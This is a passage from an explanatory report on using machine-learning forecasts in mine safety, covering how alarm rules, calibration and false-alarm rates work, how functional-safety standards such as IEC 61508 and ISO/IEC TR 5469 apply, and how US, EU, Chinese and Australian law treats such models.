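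A deeper disagreement, which also divides earthquake researchers, is about whether a large rupture begins differently from a small one. If the same kind of crack sometimes stops after a metre and sometimes runs for a hundred, its early vibrations may not reveal its final size. Tremor counts typically follow the relation

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of tremors of at least magnitude M, a reflects the overall level of activity and b is often close to 1. With b equal to 1, a mine that records 1,000 tremors of at least magnitude 0 can expect about ten of at least magnitude 2. A surge in small tremors then raises the chance of a large one without identifying which tremor it will be. If the chance of a damaging burst rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per shift, the forecast has found a tenfold increase in danger, but 999 of every 1,000 such shifts will still pass without a burst.

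Mine operators have advantages over earthquake forecasters. Their sensors are much closer to the source, and their engineers know when cutting or blasting will change the load. They can also slow the advance of the face, relieve stress by drilling or blasting, and keep people away in the hours after a blast. These measures can save lives even when nobody knows exactly when a burst will happen.

The evidence so far supports ranking places and periods by risk much better than it supports predicting individual bursts. Cao and colleagues report that existing systems can't give a warning in the last seconds before a burst and that alarms often come only after it. They explain that violent failure follows extremely quickly once cracks reach a critical state. Stronger evidence for prediction would come from a system that issued dated forecasts for specified areas over several years, with every burst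 and false alarm recorded.

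## Turning a model's score into an alarm

A model that forecasts methane or detects signs of fire produces a score, and a separate rule determines when that score sets off a light, a siren or a power cut. The mine can change the rule without retraining the model. The same scores may produce one alarm a month under one rule and several a day under another.

### Limits, resets and delays

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever the score passes a fixed limit. If the score hovers near the limit, the alarm keeps starting and stopping. With a limit of 0.30, successive scores of 0.29, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.32 set it off twice. A lower reset level prevents this. If the alarm starts at 0.30 and stops only below 0.20, the same scores cause one alarm. The 2016 Chinese limits for cutting and restoring power at longwall faces worked this way.

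A persistence rule raises an alarm only if a high score lasts. Li and colleagues required their methane risk score to be high for half of a 12-second window, and also tested a looser and a stricter rule. Requiring three high seconds out of six raised the effective warning rate from 0.848 to 0.853, and requiring 17 out of 24 lowered it to 0.838. The stricter rule therefore missed few additional warnings, but the test didn't measure how many false alarms the rule prevented.

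The system's warnings lasted 32 seconds on average and took up 2.23 percent of the time. If that percentage refers to the whole record, the system gave about 60 warnings a day, while methane reached the warning level fewer than seven times a day. Several brief warnings may belong to the same exceedance, so merging them would lower the count.

Under the US rule in eCFR's *Atmospheric monitoring systems*, a coal mine may delay a carbon monoxide signal by up to three minutes if it can demonstrate a need, and only to screen out sources other than fire. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which wrote the rule, says in *Underground Coal Mine Ventilation* (2004) that three minutes is the longest delay needed to eliminate signals from passing diesel equipment. The agency expects mines to fix badly maintained engines before asking for a delay, and suggests shielded cable where radio interference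 causes spikes. For automatic power cuts in one category of gassy metal and nonmetal mines, the text in J. J. Keller permits a delay of only 30 seconds.

Any delay reduces the lead time. Some carbon monoxide sensors take two minutes to respond, so with a three-minute delay the alarm could come five minutes after the gas arrives.

### Voting between sensors

A voting rule gives an alarm when enough sensors indicate danger. Suppose three sensors each catch 90 percent of dangerous periods and wrongly flag 5 percent of normal ones, and their errors are independent.

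| Alarm when | Dangerous periods caught | Normal periods flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor indicates danger | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two do | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three do | 72.9% | 0.01% |

The two-out-of-three rule's advantage over a single sensor on both counts is smaller in practice when neighbouring sensors make the same mistake, as they often do because one vehicle's exhaust can reach all of them. If such shared causes account for 2 of each sensor's 5 percentage points of false alarms, the rule flags about 2.3 percent of normal periods, three times the figure in the table. A vote can also miss a real hazard that reaches only one sensor, such as a pocket of methane under the roof.

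In some belt tunnels in US coal mines, the carbon monoxide alarm goes off when one sensor reads 10 parts per million above normal, or when two consecutive sensors are both at the alert level of 5 parts per million above normal. This two-sensor vote lets the alarm go off at a lower concentration without requiring a second sensor to confirm a high reading. MSHA based the two-sensor provision partly on large-scale fire tests, in which fires could raise carbon monoxide to the alert level at consecutive sensors.

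The second sensor may take minutes to confirm the first. Sensors can be 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart where the air moves faster than 100 feet per minute. Just above that speed, gas takes almost ten minutes to travel from one sensor to the next, compared with two minutes at 500 feet per minute. Poor placement can also reverse the order in which sensors respond. During a 1995 fire at the Ohio 11 mine in Kentucky, the sensor nearest the fire was behind a post and gave its alert 30 seconds later than a sensor 1,000 feet further downwind. Software designed on the assumption that the upstream sensor responds first might have classified the fire as a fault.

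### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Consider 1,000 eight-hour windows, about 11 months of continuous operation, and suppose that methane exceeds its limit in 10 of them. A model with 90 percent recall catches 9 of the 10. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, it also flags about 50 of the 990 safe windows. Only 9 of about 59 alarms are right, a precision of 15 percent. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

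where π is the share of windows that are dangerous, R is recall and F is the false alarm rate.

Perfect recall would raise the precision to only 17 percent, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent. If only one window in 1,000 were dangerous, which is probably closer to the rate for rockbursts, the original model's precision would be less than 2 percent.

The alarms are still informative. The chance of an exceedance in a given window is 1 percent overall, 15 percent after an alarm and about 0.1 percent without one. A 15 percent chance justifies measuring the gas but is weak grounds for clearing the mine.

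### Staged responses

A mine can use stronger responses for higher scores. At a low level, the control-room operator compares neighbouring sensors and asks someone to take a hand-held reading. At a higher level, the crew slows the shearer, which reduces the release of gas but also coal output. Cutting the power removes a source of ignition but stops production. Withdrawing workers protects them even if the gas keeps rising, but it takes longest and may send them through tunnels filled with smoke from a fire.

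The federal rules for carbon monoxide already work in stages. After a single alert, staff only have to look for the cause, and the crew can keep working. According to the eCFR, when two consecutive sensors alert at the same time, staff must respond as they would to an alarm, by withdrawing the affected crews unless they know the cause is harmless.

An early warning stage helps only if it leaves enough time to act. At the VP 8 mine, the monitoring system detected a fire at a belt drive 32 minutes before the automatic fire suppression activated, according to MSHA. Methane may allow less time. Li and colleagues divided their risk score into an early stage starting at 0.30 and a high-risk stage starting at 0.55, and found that the early stage was usually short. A 15-minute check would not finish in time if the score typically passed through that stage in two minutes. The rule must also let a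 sudden rise skip stages, so that methane at the legal limit cuts the power even if nobody has finished checking the first warning.

### The cost rule

Suppose the model estimates a probability p that a window is dangerous. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the mine gives no alarm, its expected cost is pM. If it gives one, and a correct alarm costs nothing and always prevents the harm, its expected cost is (1 − p)A. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

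(1 − p)A < pM, which means p > A / (A + M)

In an invented example, slowing the shearer unnecessarily costs $2,000 in lost output, and an exceedance that trips the power costs $38,000. The cut-off is a probability of 2,000/(2,000 + 38,000), or 5 percent. At a probability of 8 percent, the expected cost is 0.92 × $2,000 = $1,840 with an alarm and 0.08 × $38,000 = $3,040 without one, so the crew should slow the shearer. At 3 percent, the costs are $1,940 and $1,140, so the crew should carry on. If slowing costs $2,000 even when the danger is real, the cut-off rises to 2,000/38,000, or 5.3 percent.

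Each response needs its own cut-off. If an unnecessary withdrawal costs $100,000 and the mine puts the cost of a crew trapped by fire at $20 million, withdrawal is justified once the probability of a fire that could trap the crew exceeds 0.5 percent. This is lower than the cut-off for slowing the shearer because the harm is much greater. A model that forecasts methane exceedances doesn't estimate that probability, so the cut-off can't be applied directly to its score.

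### When a score of 10 percent does not mean 10 percent

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 10 percent of the windows that receive a probability of 10 percent are dangerous. A high AUC doesn't guarantee this, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a correct 8 percent would become 0.8 percent, and the crew in the example would keep cutting at full speed.

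Counting the same evidence twice can make a model overconfident. A naive Bayes classifier is prone to this because it treats its inputs as independent. Suppose the chance of danger is 1 percent, and a high reading at either of two sensors multiplies the odds by ten. One high reading raises the probability to 9 percent. If both sensors read high, the classifier gives 50 percent. But if the second sensor only duplicates the first, the correct probability is still 9 percent.

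Balancing the training data causes a similar error. Researchers often add or select dangerous cases until they are as common as safe ones. If only 1 percent of windows in the mine are dangerous, the odds from such a model are 99 times too high. A score of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a real probability of about 8 percent. This correction assumes that the added cases resemble real ones.

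Some scores aren't meant as probabilities. GasNet's score measures reconstruction error, and a risk score of 0.30 from Li and colleagues' system doesn't mean a 30 percent chance of an exceedance. To use the cost rule, a mine would first have to fit a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. Two common methods are fitting an S-shaped logistic curve and isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down. Both need data that the model didn't use in training.

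Rare hazards provide little data for checking calibration. If 1,000 windows each have a true event probability of 1 percent, the expected number of events is 10, but anything from about 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A mine with frequent methane exceedances could check calibration within months, but a mine with one rockburst a year couldn't realistically do so from its own records.

### How people respond to false alarms

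The evidence from mining is mostly testimony and individual cases. When MSHA was drafting its 2004 rule, some commenters wanted every carbon monoxide alert to go automatically to the affected crews. Others said that miners took the signals less seriously in places with frequent nuisance alarms, often from diesel exhaust. MSHA agreed that numerous alerts could lead to complacency and cited a "cry wolf" syndrome as its main reason for not sending single alerts to the crews. It also began requiring mines to tell crews before and after any calibration that would set off their alarms. NIOSH told MSHA that newer systems had fewer failures and false alarms, which had addressed earlier concerns about reliability. These accounts do not measure how often miners ignored an alarm.

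Francart found that some mines had raised their alarm levels, which is firmer evidence because it concerns what mines did. But this shows how managers responded to nuisance alarms, not whether crews reacted more slowly.

A decision by FMSHRC (2013), the US mine safety review commission, includes interview notes about a worker who went underground to burn bolt holes in a metal part of a conveyor. When a carbon monoxide alarm went off, he called the surface to have the security guard silence it. According to the notes, he probably also turned off his portable gas detector then. One case can't show how common this is, but it illustrates a weakness in any exception for harmless causes, because a cutting torch that gives off carbon monoxide can also start a fire.

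Other industries have studied alarm fatigue for longer. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Alarm Fatigue* traces the first documented study to a 1974 report on machines for warming hospital patients with hypothermia. The machines' lights blinked constantly, both in normal operation and to warn of burns, and nurses stopped noticing the warnings. Operators in a mine control room could plausibly stop noticing alarms in the same way, but the hospital results don't show how many false alarms they would tolerate.

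A crew can also miss an alarm because nobody is near the alarm unit. One commenter told MSHA that if a section's only unit was at the feeder, where coal is loaded onto the belt, 30 to 40 minutes could pass before anyone returned there. The agency suggested that a mine could cut power to longwall equipment when an alarm arrived, so that the crew would see or hear it.

The cost rule ignores the fact that false alarms can make a crew less likely to act on later alarms. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 10 dangerous windows, the crew acts on only half of the alarms because most are false. The model catches 9 exceedances, but the crew prevents only 4.5 on average. With a higher cut-off, recall might fall to 70 percent and the false alarm rate to 1 percent, giving 7 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. If the crew then acted on 90 percent of alarms, it would prevent 6.3 exceedances on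 average. These response rates are invented, and a mine would need to measure its own before choosing a cut-off this way.

US rules require mines to record the time, sensor and cause of every alert and alarm, but not how long people took to respond. Recording response times too would let researchers test whether people respond more slowly after a week with many false alarms.

### Uncertainty and abstention

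A single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. One way to estimate this is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their results. Five models that give probabilities of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 percent have the same average, 7 percent, as five that give 1, 2, 3, 9 and 20 percent, but the wider spread gives the operator a stronger reason to order a hand measurement. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five may have learned from the same faulty sensor.

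Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast by using the sizes of past errors. Suppose a mine sets aside 99 methane forecasts not used in training and ranks their absolute errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.15 percentage points, the range for a new forecast of 0.90 percent is 0.75 to 1.05 percent. Ranges built this way contain the true value at least 90 percent of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

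Even when this guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases. If methane is steady in 990 of 1,000 windows and jumps in the other ten, the ranges could miss every jump and still contain the true value 99 percent of the time. A narrow range could therefore reassure an operator just before the gas rises.

A model can also abstain, which means it returns no classification and prompts a check. In the shearer example, suppose a hand measurement costs $400 and always gives the right answer in time. Checking is cheaper than an immediate alarm if (1 − p) × 2,000 is more than 400, and cheaper than doing nothing if p × 38,000 is more than 400. Checking is therefore worthwhile when p is between about 1 and 80 percent. In practice the range is narrower, because some checks come too late and a real danger still requires the crew to slow down. The model should also abstain when readings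 are missing or unlike anything in its training data, whatever probability it calculates.

Most of these methods become less reliable as the mine changes. As the face advances, the gas content of the coal and the route of the air may change, and last month's errors then no longer represent this month's. If the share of dangerous windows rises from 1 to 3 percent while recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, the chance of danger after an alarm rises from 15 to 36 percent, but a model calibrated on the old data will still output 15 percent. Recalibrating on the latest few weeks helps with common events, but those weeks contain too few examples of rare ones.

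Successful alarms also distort the calibration data. If the crew responds to an alarm by slowing the shearer and methane stays below the limit, a model recalibrated on the log would give a lower probability the next time the same readings appeared. The log therefore needs to include what the crew did.

A mine needs a fallback for when its model abstains, because an operator may mistake a blank screen for a safe reading. It could follow the federal procedure for failed fire sensors while keeping the ordinary threshold alarms active. According to the eCFR, if one sensor stops working, the belt may keep running only while a trained person continuously monitors the air at that spot. If two or more adjacent sensors fail, trained people must either stand at each one or patrol the whole affected area every hour.

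## The reliability required of a safety system and where machine learning fits

The threshold alarms that a mine falls back on can also fail. A poisoned gas sensor may read low, or a relay may stick and leave a shearer running in explosive gas. Functional safety, a branch of engineering, sets limits on how often such systems may fail and specifies the evidence their designers must produce. Its methods suit fairly simple devices and are hard to apply to a trained model.

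### Safety functions, demands and hidden failures

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a specific hazard appears, such as disconnecting the shearer when methane at its monitor reaches 2.0 percent. Engineers call such an automatic power cut a trip. A trip depends on every part of the chain from the sensor to the circuit breaker. A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act.

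If the relay opens when there is no gas, production stops but nobody is in danger. If the sensor's cable breaks, the control unit can detect the lost signal and cut the power. But a catalytic sensor poisoned by silicone still gives plausible readings, so the protection may be lost for weeks before test gas or real methane reveals the fault. The rate of these dangerous undetected failures largely determines how far a mine can rely on the trip.

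Designers try to make safety systems cut the power when a fault occurs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Methane-Monitoring Systems* (2020) requires US methane monitors to "fail safe", meaning that the electrical failure of a critical component must switch off both the monitor and its machine. Sensor poisoning doesn't trigger this shutdown because it leaves the circuit intact, so regular tests with gas are still necessary.

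### The SIL bands and the test interval

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as a basic standard for all industries that covers hardware and software and treats failure as a matter of probability. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
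|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that face no more than one demand a year, and the hourly failure rate applies to those that face more.

For a single device, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

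PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between tests. Just after a test, the device works. The chance that it has failed then grows almost in a straight line to λT just before the next test, so the average is half of that. The approximation assumes that λT is small, that each test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate.

Suppose a methane trip has 0.00001 dangerous undetected failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. With a test every 4,380 hours (six months), the average probability of failure is 0.00001 × 4,380 / 2, or 0.022, which is in the SIL 1 range. With a test every 730 hours (one month), the same hardware has an average probability of failure of 0.0037, which is in the SIL 2 range.

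US coal mines must calibrate methane monitors at least every 31 days, according to NIOSH, which is close to the monthly interval in this example. China's 2016 rules required mines to test the methane power cut every 15 days, which would lower the figure to 0.0018.

A proof test is meant to reveal hidden faults anywhere in the chain. Calibrating the sensor alone doesn't show that the breaker will open. NIOSH notes that the calibration gas usually contains 2.5 percent methane, enough to trip a monitor set at 2.0 percent, so a technician who leaves the trip connected can test the whole chain at once.

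If the monthly test finds only 80 percent of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden until a yearly overhaul, the average probability of failure is 0.8 × 0.0037 + 0.2 × 0.0438, or about 0.012, which puts the trip back in the SIL 1 range.

Demands on some methane trips are too frequent for this formula to apply. Li and colleagues found 79 exceedances of the 1.5 percent level in 15 weeks of the Polish records, so a trip at that level would need to meet a target for dangerous failures per hour. A single device with 0.00001 such failures per hour falls just outside the SIL 1 band. Testing it more often barely helps, because the next demand will probably come before the next test.

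### Redundancy and shared causes of failure

A second device can protect the mine while the first has a hidden fault. The average probability that both have failed is about (λT)²/3 if either device can cut the power alone, their failures are independent, and staff test them at the same time. With the earlier failure rate and six-monthly tests, this is 0.0006, compared with 0.022 for one device.

Devices at the same mine rarely fail independently. A silicone spray can poison two neighbouring catalytic sensors, and a technician may calibrate both from the same mislabelled gas bottle. Engineers call this common-cause failure and represent the share of failures that affect both devices by β:

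PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

If β is 10 percent, the probability rises from 0.0006 to 0.0027, and shared causes account for about four-fifths of the new total. Adding a third identical sensor would therefore reduce it only slightly. Replacing one catalytic sensor with an infrared one could reduce it more, because silicone doesn't poison the infrared sensor.

For a system to meet a SIL, IEC 61508 requires both a low probability of hardware failure and a controlled process for specifying, designing, testing and changing the system. The process is required because a programming error can disable every copy of a device at once.

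### Detector standards and mine approvals

The IEC 60079-29 series covers flammable-gas detectors. Part 1 sets performance tests, including tests for mine methane detectors, and part 2 covers the selection, installation and maintenance of detectors. Part 3 gives guidance on the functional safety of fixed systems. The European standard EN 50271 adds requirements for detectors that use software. An instrument that passes the performance tests measures gas acceptably under the test conditions, but a model that uses its readings could still give a wrong forecast.

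US mines also need approved equipment, and under the Code of Federal Regulations MSHA certifies the methane-monitoring systems used with it in gassy mines. MSHA's test procedure uses mixtures of 1.5 and 2.1 percent methane and a chamber that exposes parts to heavy dust for four hours.

These rules date from 1966 and were still in force in June 2026, as the eCFR's *Consultation* shows. They suit a device with a fixed response. To change any feature of a certified system, a manufacturer must first submit complete drawings and specifications for the change and obtain MSHA's approval. MSHA decides whether to test again. If a learned model were part of the certified system, retraining it monthly could require 12 applications a year.

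### Why a learned model fits badly

The most detailed guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It uses IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one that has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, manufacture or procedure. Most of a trained model's errors are systematic. If a model misses a slow methane rise during a fan fault, it will miss it again whenever the same readings appear.

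The formula λT/2 doesn't describe such errors. Testing the model doesn't correct them, whereas replacing a poisoned sensor restores detection. A second copy of the model on another computer protects against a hardware fault but makes the same mistakes. Different models trained on the same records may also share many of them.

The probability of a miss also depends on the conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misses 1 percent of ordinary gas rises and 40 percent of those caused by a fan failure. If fan failures cause one in 40 demands in the test data, the model misses about 2 percent overall, which appears to meet SIL 1. At a mine where fan failures cause a quarter of demands, the same model misses nearly 11 percent, which is outside the SIL 1 band.

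An engineer can specify a threshold trip in one sentence and check every possible reading. A sensor that displays methane from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 0.01 has 10,001 possible values. The forecasting example with 28 sensors and a ten-minute window had 1,120 inputs. Even if each input could only be high or low, there would be about 10³³⁷ combinations, too many to check.

For a learned model, the training data largely take the place of a written specification. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Retraining a model with more examples of fan failures may correct one weakness but also change how the model responds to a burst of gas from the goaf. Engineers therefore have to repeat the other tests after retraining, as well as check the correction.

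A model that is never updated can also become less accurate. One of the report's examples of drift is a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which changes the model's inputs even if the gas hasn't changed. Continuous learning could adapt the model to the new sensor, but the model would then differ from the version that engineers tested.

A threshold trip has systematic weaknesses too, since it can't respond to gas that never reaches its sensor. But engineers can state that limit in advance and add another sensor, whereas they often discover a neural network's weaknesses only after it makes a mistake.

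### What the guidance on AI proposes

TR 5469 notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It offers guidance rather than certification requirements, and classifies an AI component by its role, from A1 to D. The mining examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a mine |
|---|---|---|
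| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in the safety system | A network that trips the shearer |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions | A diagnostic tool that flags a drifting sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A model that helps them choose alarm settings |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A forecast that lets the crew slow the shearer before a trip |
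| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A production report on a separate computer |

The classification also considers how well engineers can verify the technology. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods where it falls short of them, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. A simple formula with a few understood inputs might be Class I, but according to the report, deep learning models will probably be Class II or III.

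For levels A1 to C, the report provides no way to use Class III technology and allows only offline training. Even an advisory system, such as a methane forecast that crews rely on to avoid trips, would therefore not fit the scheme if it retrained itself every night.

The report also describes ways to limit the harm from a wrong output. A monitor can check whether the model's inputs resemble its training data and, if they don't, switch to a conventional controller or cut the power. Simple limits on each input are unlikely to find every gap in the training data. They would miss the earlier example of 0.6 percent methane with the shearer idle, because each reading is normal by itself.

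Another option is a conventional "safety cage" that restricts the model's output to a safe range. For example, a mine could use a model to set the shearer's speed while a fixed rule reduced the maximum speed as methane rose. If the rule is very strict, it determines the speed nearly all the time and the model adds little.

Testing under TR 5469 starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers check that the data include every dangerous scenario they have identified, with its reasonable variations and enough varied examples of each. They also check that small changes in the readings don't change the result. A mine could list "main fan slows while the shearer is cutting" as a scenario and look for cases with high and low barometric pressure, or with one methane sensor out of service. Simulation can fill some gaps, but engineers must first show that it matches real measurements.

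The successor to TR 5469 is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* titles part 1 "Requirements", and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, part 3 was still a committee draft when a comment period closed in April 2026. Requirements would give assessors something definite to check, which TR 5469 mostly doesn't.

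Another approach is to build a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a framework for doing this throughout a model's development. It stresses that such an argument is meaningful only within the wider system and its operating conditions. A methane model's accuracy at one longwall therefore does not establish that the model is safe to use at another mine.

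### A model that only advises

In this design, the model sends forecasts or warnings to the control room, and the threshold trip works as before. The mine can install the model without altering the certified monitor, and a wrong forecast can't directly disable the trip.

Good advice can also reduce the number of demands on a trip. A trip that fails on 0.022 of demands and faces one demand a year would miss one about every 46 years. If forecasts let crews prevent half of the demands, the same trip would miss one about every 91 years.

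The benefit depends on someone noticing the advice and acting in time. The model can also increase risk if managers use its forecasts to cut faster and keep methane closer to the limit, because demands on the safety system would then become more frequent. An operator who trusts a screen showing no warning may postpone a hand measurement. An advisory model may therefore affect safety even if it is not connected to the breaker, which is why TR 5469 puts systems that change the demand rate in level C rather than level D.

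### A model that can add a trip but never block one

Here the model and the threshold each control a relay, and the breaker's control circuit runs through both relays. Opening either one cuts the power, and both must be closed to restore it. The model must have no access to the threshold's settings, calibration or reset.

This arrangement lets the model respond to a hazard the threshold has missed, without waiting for an operator. If the threshold trip fails on 0.022 of demands and the model independently catches 70 percent of those cases, the combined probability of failure drops to about 0.007. If half of the threshold's failures come from a faulty sensor that also causes the model to miss the hazard, the combined probability drops only to about 0.014. A cautious designer would make the threshold trip reliable enough by itself and treat any protection from the model as extra.

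False trips are the main drawback. With a decision every ten minutes, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would stop work at the face more than once a day. A rate of one in 10,000 would reduce this to one stop every 69 days on average, but the model would miss more real hazards. Frequent stops could tempt staff to bypass the relay. A trip that stops a local fan can itself create a hazard, so the model should disconnect only equipment that can safely be switched off.

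The designer must also decide whether the model's relay opens or stays closed when the computer running the model crashes. If the relay opens, every software fault stops production. If it stays closed, the mine loses only the extra protection, provided the threshold trip still works. Keeping the relay closed and alerting the operator seems better, but this would be unacceptable for the threshold relay.

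Automatic action is easier to justify with this design than with the other two, because the mine doesn't have to prove that the model catches every hazard. The mine still has to show that false trips are rare and that the two relays are actually separate.

### A model that replaces the threshold trip

A replacement model would have sole control over cutting the power. It could cut the power before methane reached the sensor's limit, or when gas and failing airflow formed a dangerous combination that no single limit covers. It could also leave the power on during a calibration peak that would otherwise stop the face needlessly. Fewer nuisance trips would give staff less reason to bypass the system.

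The same ability to ignore a high reading is the strongest argument against the design. A model allowed to override the threshold when it recognises calibration or exhaust replaces the threshold circuit in those cases, even if the circuit remains in place. If the model mistakes a real gas rise for a calibration, the shearer keeps running.

Published models are also far less reliable than a trip needs to be. Li and colleagues' methane risk score gave no advance warning in 7.5 percent of the windows in which methane reached 1.0 percent. A single threshold device, tested monthly and with the failure rate used earlier, would fail on about 0.4 percent of demands. The researchers did not design their score as a trip, so the comparison shows only the size of the gap. A mine would need records of hundreds of real events to show that a new model had closed the gap, and few mines have them.

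Replacing a threshold with a model might eventually make sense for a hazard that has no adequate threshold, such as a rockburst, but there the model would be adding protection where little exists. Direct measurement already works fairly well for methane, and a mine can keep it and still get most of a model's benefit.

### The law in the United States

US law effectively rules out replacing the methane monitor on coal-face machinery with a machine learning model. The federal rule in FindLaw's *Methane monitors* bases the power cut on the measured concentration, so a prediction that methane would soon return to safe levels would not legally justify keeping the machine running.

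The rule doesn't mention machine learning or prevent a mine operator from acting earlier on a forecast, so an advisory model is the easiest to introduce. Adding a second relay to an approved machine would probably require MSHA's approval, even if the relay could only cut the power.

U.S. federal policy favours wider use of AI in mines. The Department of Energy's *DOE and DOL Partner to Advance Mining Innovation and Safety* (2026) announced a five-year agreement with the Department of Labor, signed in July 2026, on joint research, testing and demonstration projects, partly to improve hazard detection. The agreement doesn't relax the approval rules, but its demonstration projects could supply evidence that manufacturers now lack.

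### The law in the European Union

EU product law treats a model on a machine differently from one in a gas-monitoring network. The machine falls under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions. The regulation covers machinery such as shearers but excludes mine winding gear, the hoists that carry people and material up a shaft. Its definition of a safety component includes software sold separately to perform a safety function.

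According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the regulation requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". It is unclear whether this covers a model that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the model evolved during training, and expects most machine-learning components to face the stricter requirements. Intertek sells certification services and would gain from that reading. "Self-evolving" more naturally describes a system that changes in use, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on this narrower meaning without guidance from regulators.

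The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses. It also removed machinery from the products to which the requirements apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, Germany's occupational safety and standards commission, describes the machinery change as a late proposal that long remained contentious.

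A fixed methane network is more likely to fall under ATEX, the EU law on equipment for explosive atmospheres, than under the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act still applies directly to ATEX products. A methane trip that uses machine learning could therefore have to meet the Act's requirements from August 2028, while a similar model on a shearer would fall under the Machinery Regulation.

The supplier's stated purpose will also matter. Under the 2026 changes, a component performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely to assist users or optimise performance does not. However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. This could include a methane forecast that a supplier presents as a way to avoid lost production, if crews rely on it when deciding whether to keep cutting.

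Models on the market before August 2028 can stay on the market under the old rules unless their design changes significantly. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining on a new longwall face counts as a significant design change. For mines that retrain regularly, this question may matter more than the start date.

### The law in China and Australia

China's 2016 *Coal Mine Safety Regulations* barred coal mines from using listed products without a mining safety mark, a certificate specific to mining equipment. They also required the methane-triggered power cut to keep working if the monitoring system's main computer or cable failed. A model running only on a surface server could not meet that condition alone, though it could advise operators or send an additional trip signal. The 2016 regulations had no separate provisions for machine learning. They have since been revised, so a mine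 would need to check its design against the revised version.

In Australia, it is mainly the states that regulate mine safety. Queensland's *Coal Mining Safety and Health Act 1999* requires operators to keep risk within acceptable limits and as low as reasonably achievable. New South Wales requires them to control risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Both states require management plans for major hazards such as gas, fire and ground failure, and an operator could include a machine learning model in such a plan if it can justify the choice. Both also set methane levels at which electrical equipment must lose power, so a forecast can supplement this automatic shutoff but can't replace it.

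## How far the published false-alarm and miss rates can be trusted

Before relying on a model's warnings, mine operators need to know how many real events it misses and how often it gives a false alarm. Both figures depend on how researchers designed the test. If the test includes only dangerous periods, a model that sounds the alarm constantly will miss no events and record no false alarms. A model will also look better than it is if its training data included near-copies of the test data.

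### Point adjustment in the GasNet test

GasNet found all eight abnormal intervals at the Xinyuan mine, but its recall of 1.000 relies on point adjustment. Each interval lasts an hour and contains 13 time steps five minutes apart, counting both ends. If GasNet flagged only one of the 13, ordinary scoring would count one hit and 12 misses, while point adjustment would count 13 hits.

The adjustment rule is sensible because a crew needs one alarm per event, not 13, but it also raises the precision. GasNet's precision of 0.881 comes from 104 adjusted hits and 14 false steps (104/118). If GasNet flagged just one step in each interval, its unadjusted precision would be 8/22, or 36 percent, and its unadjusted recall 8/104, or 8 percent. The actual unadjusted values lie between these and the published ones. Mao and colleagues give only adjusted figures, and they warn that these do not represent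 the model's step-by-step performance in live use.

Random flags can also score well under point adjustment when intervals contain many steps. A model that flagged 5 percent of steps at random would flag at least one step in a 13-step interval 49 percent of the time. With one-minute steps, the same hour would contain 61 steps, and the chance would rise to 96 percent. Chance doesn't explain GasNet's result, because the model flagged only 0.17 percent of normal steps, and random flags at that rate would find about 2 percent of the intervals.

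The adjusted recall does not measure lead time. The labelled interval is the hour before a recorded event, so a flag five minutes before the event counts as much as one 55 minutes before it.

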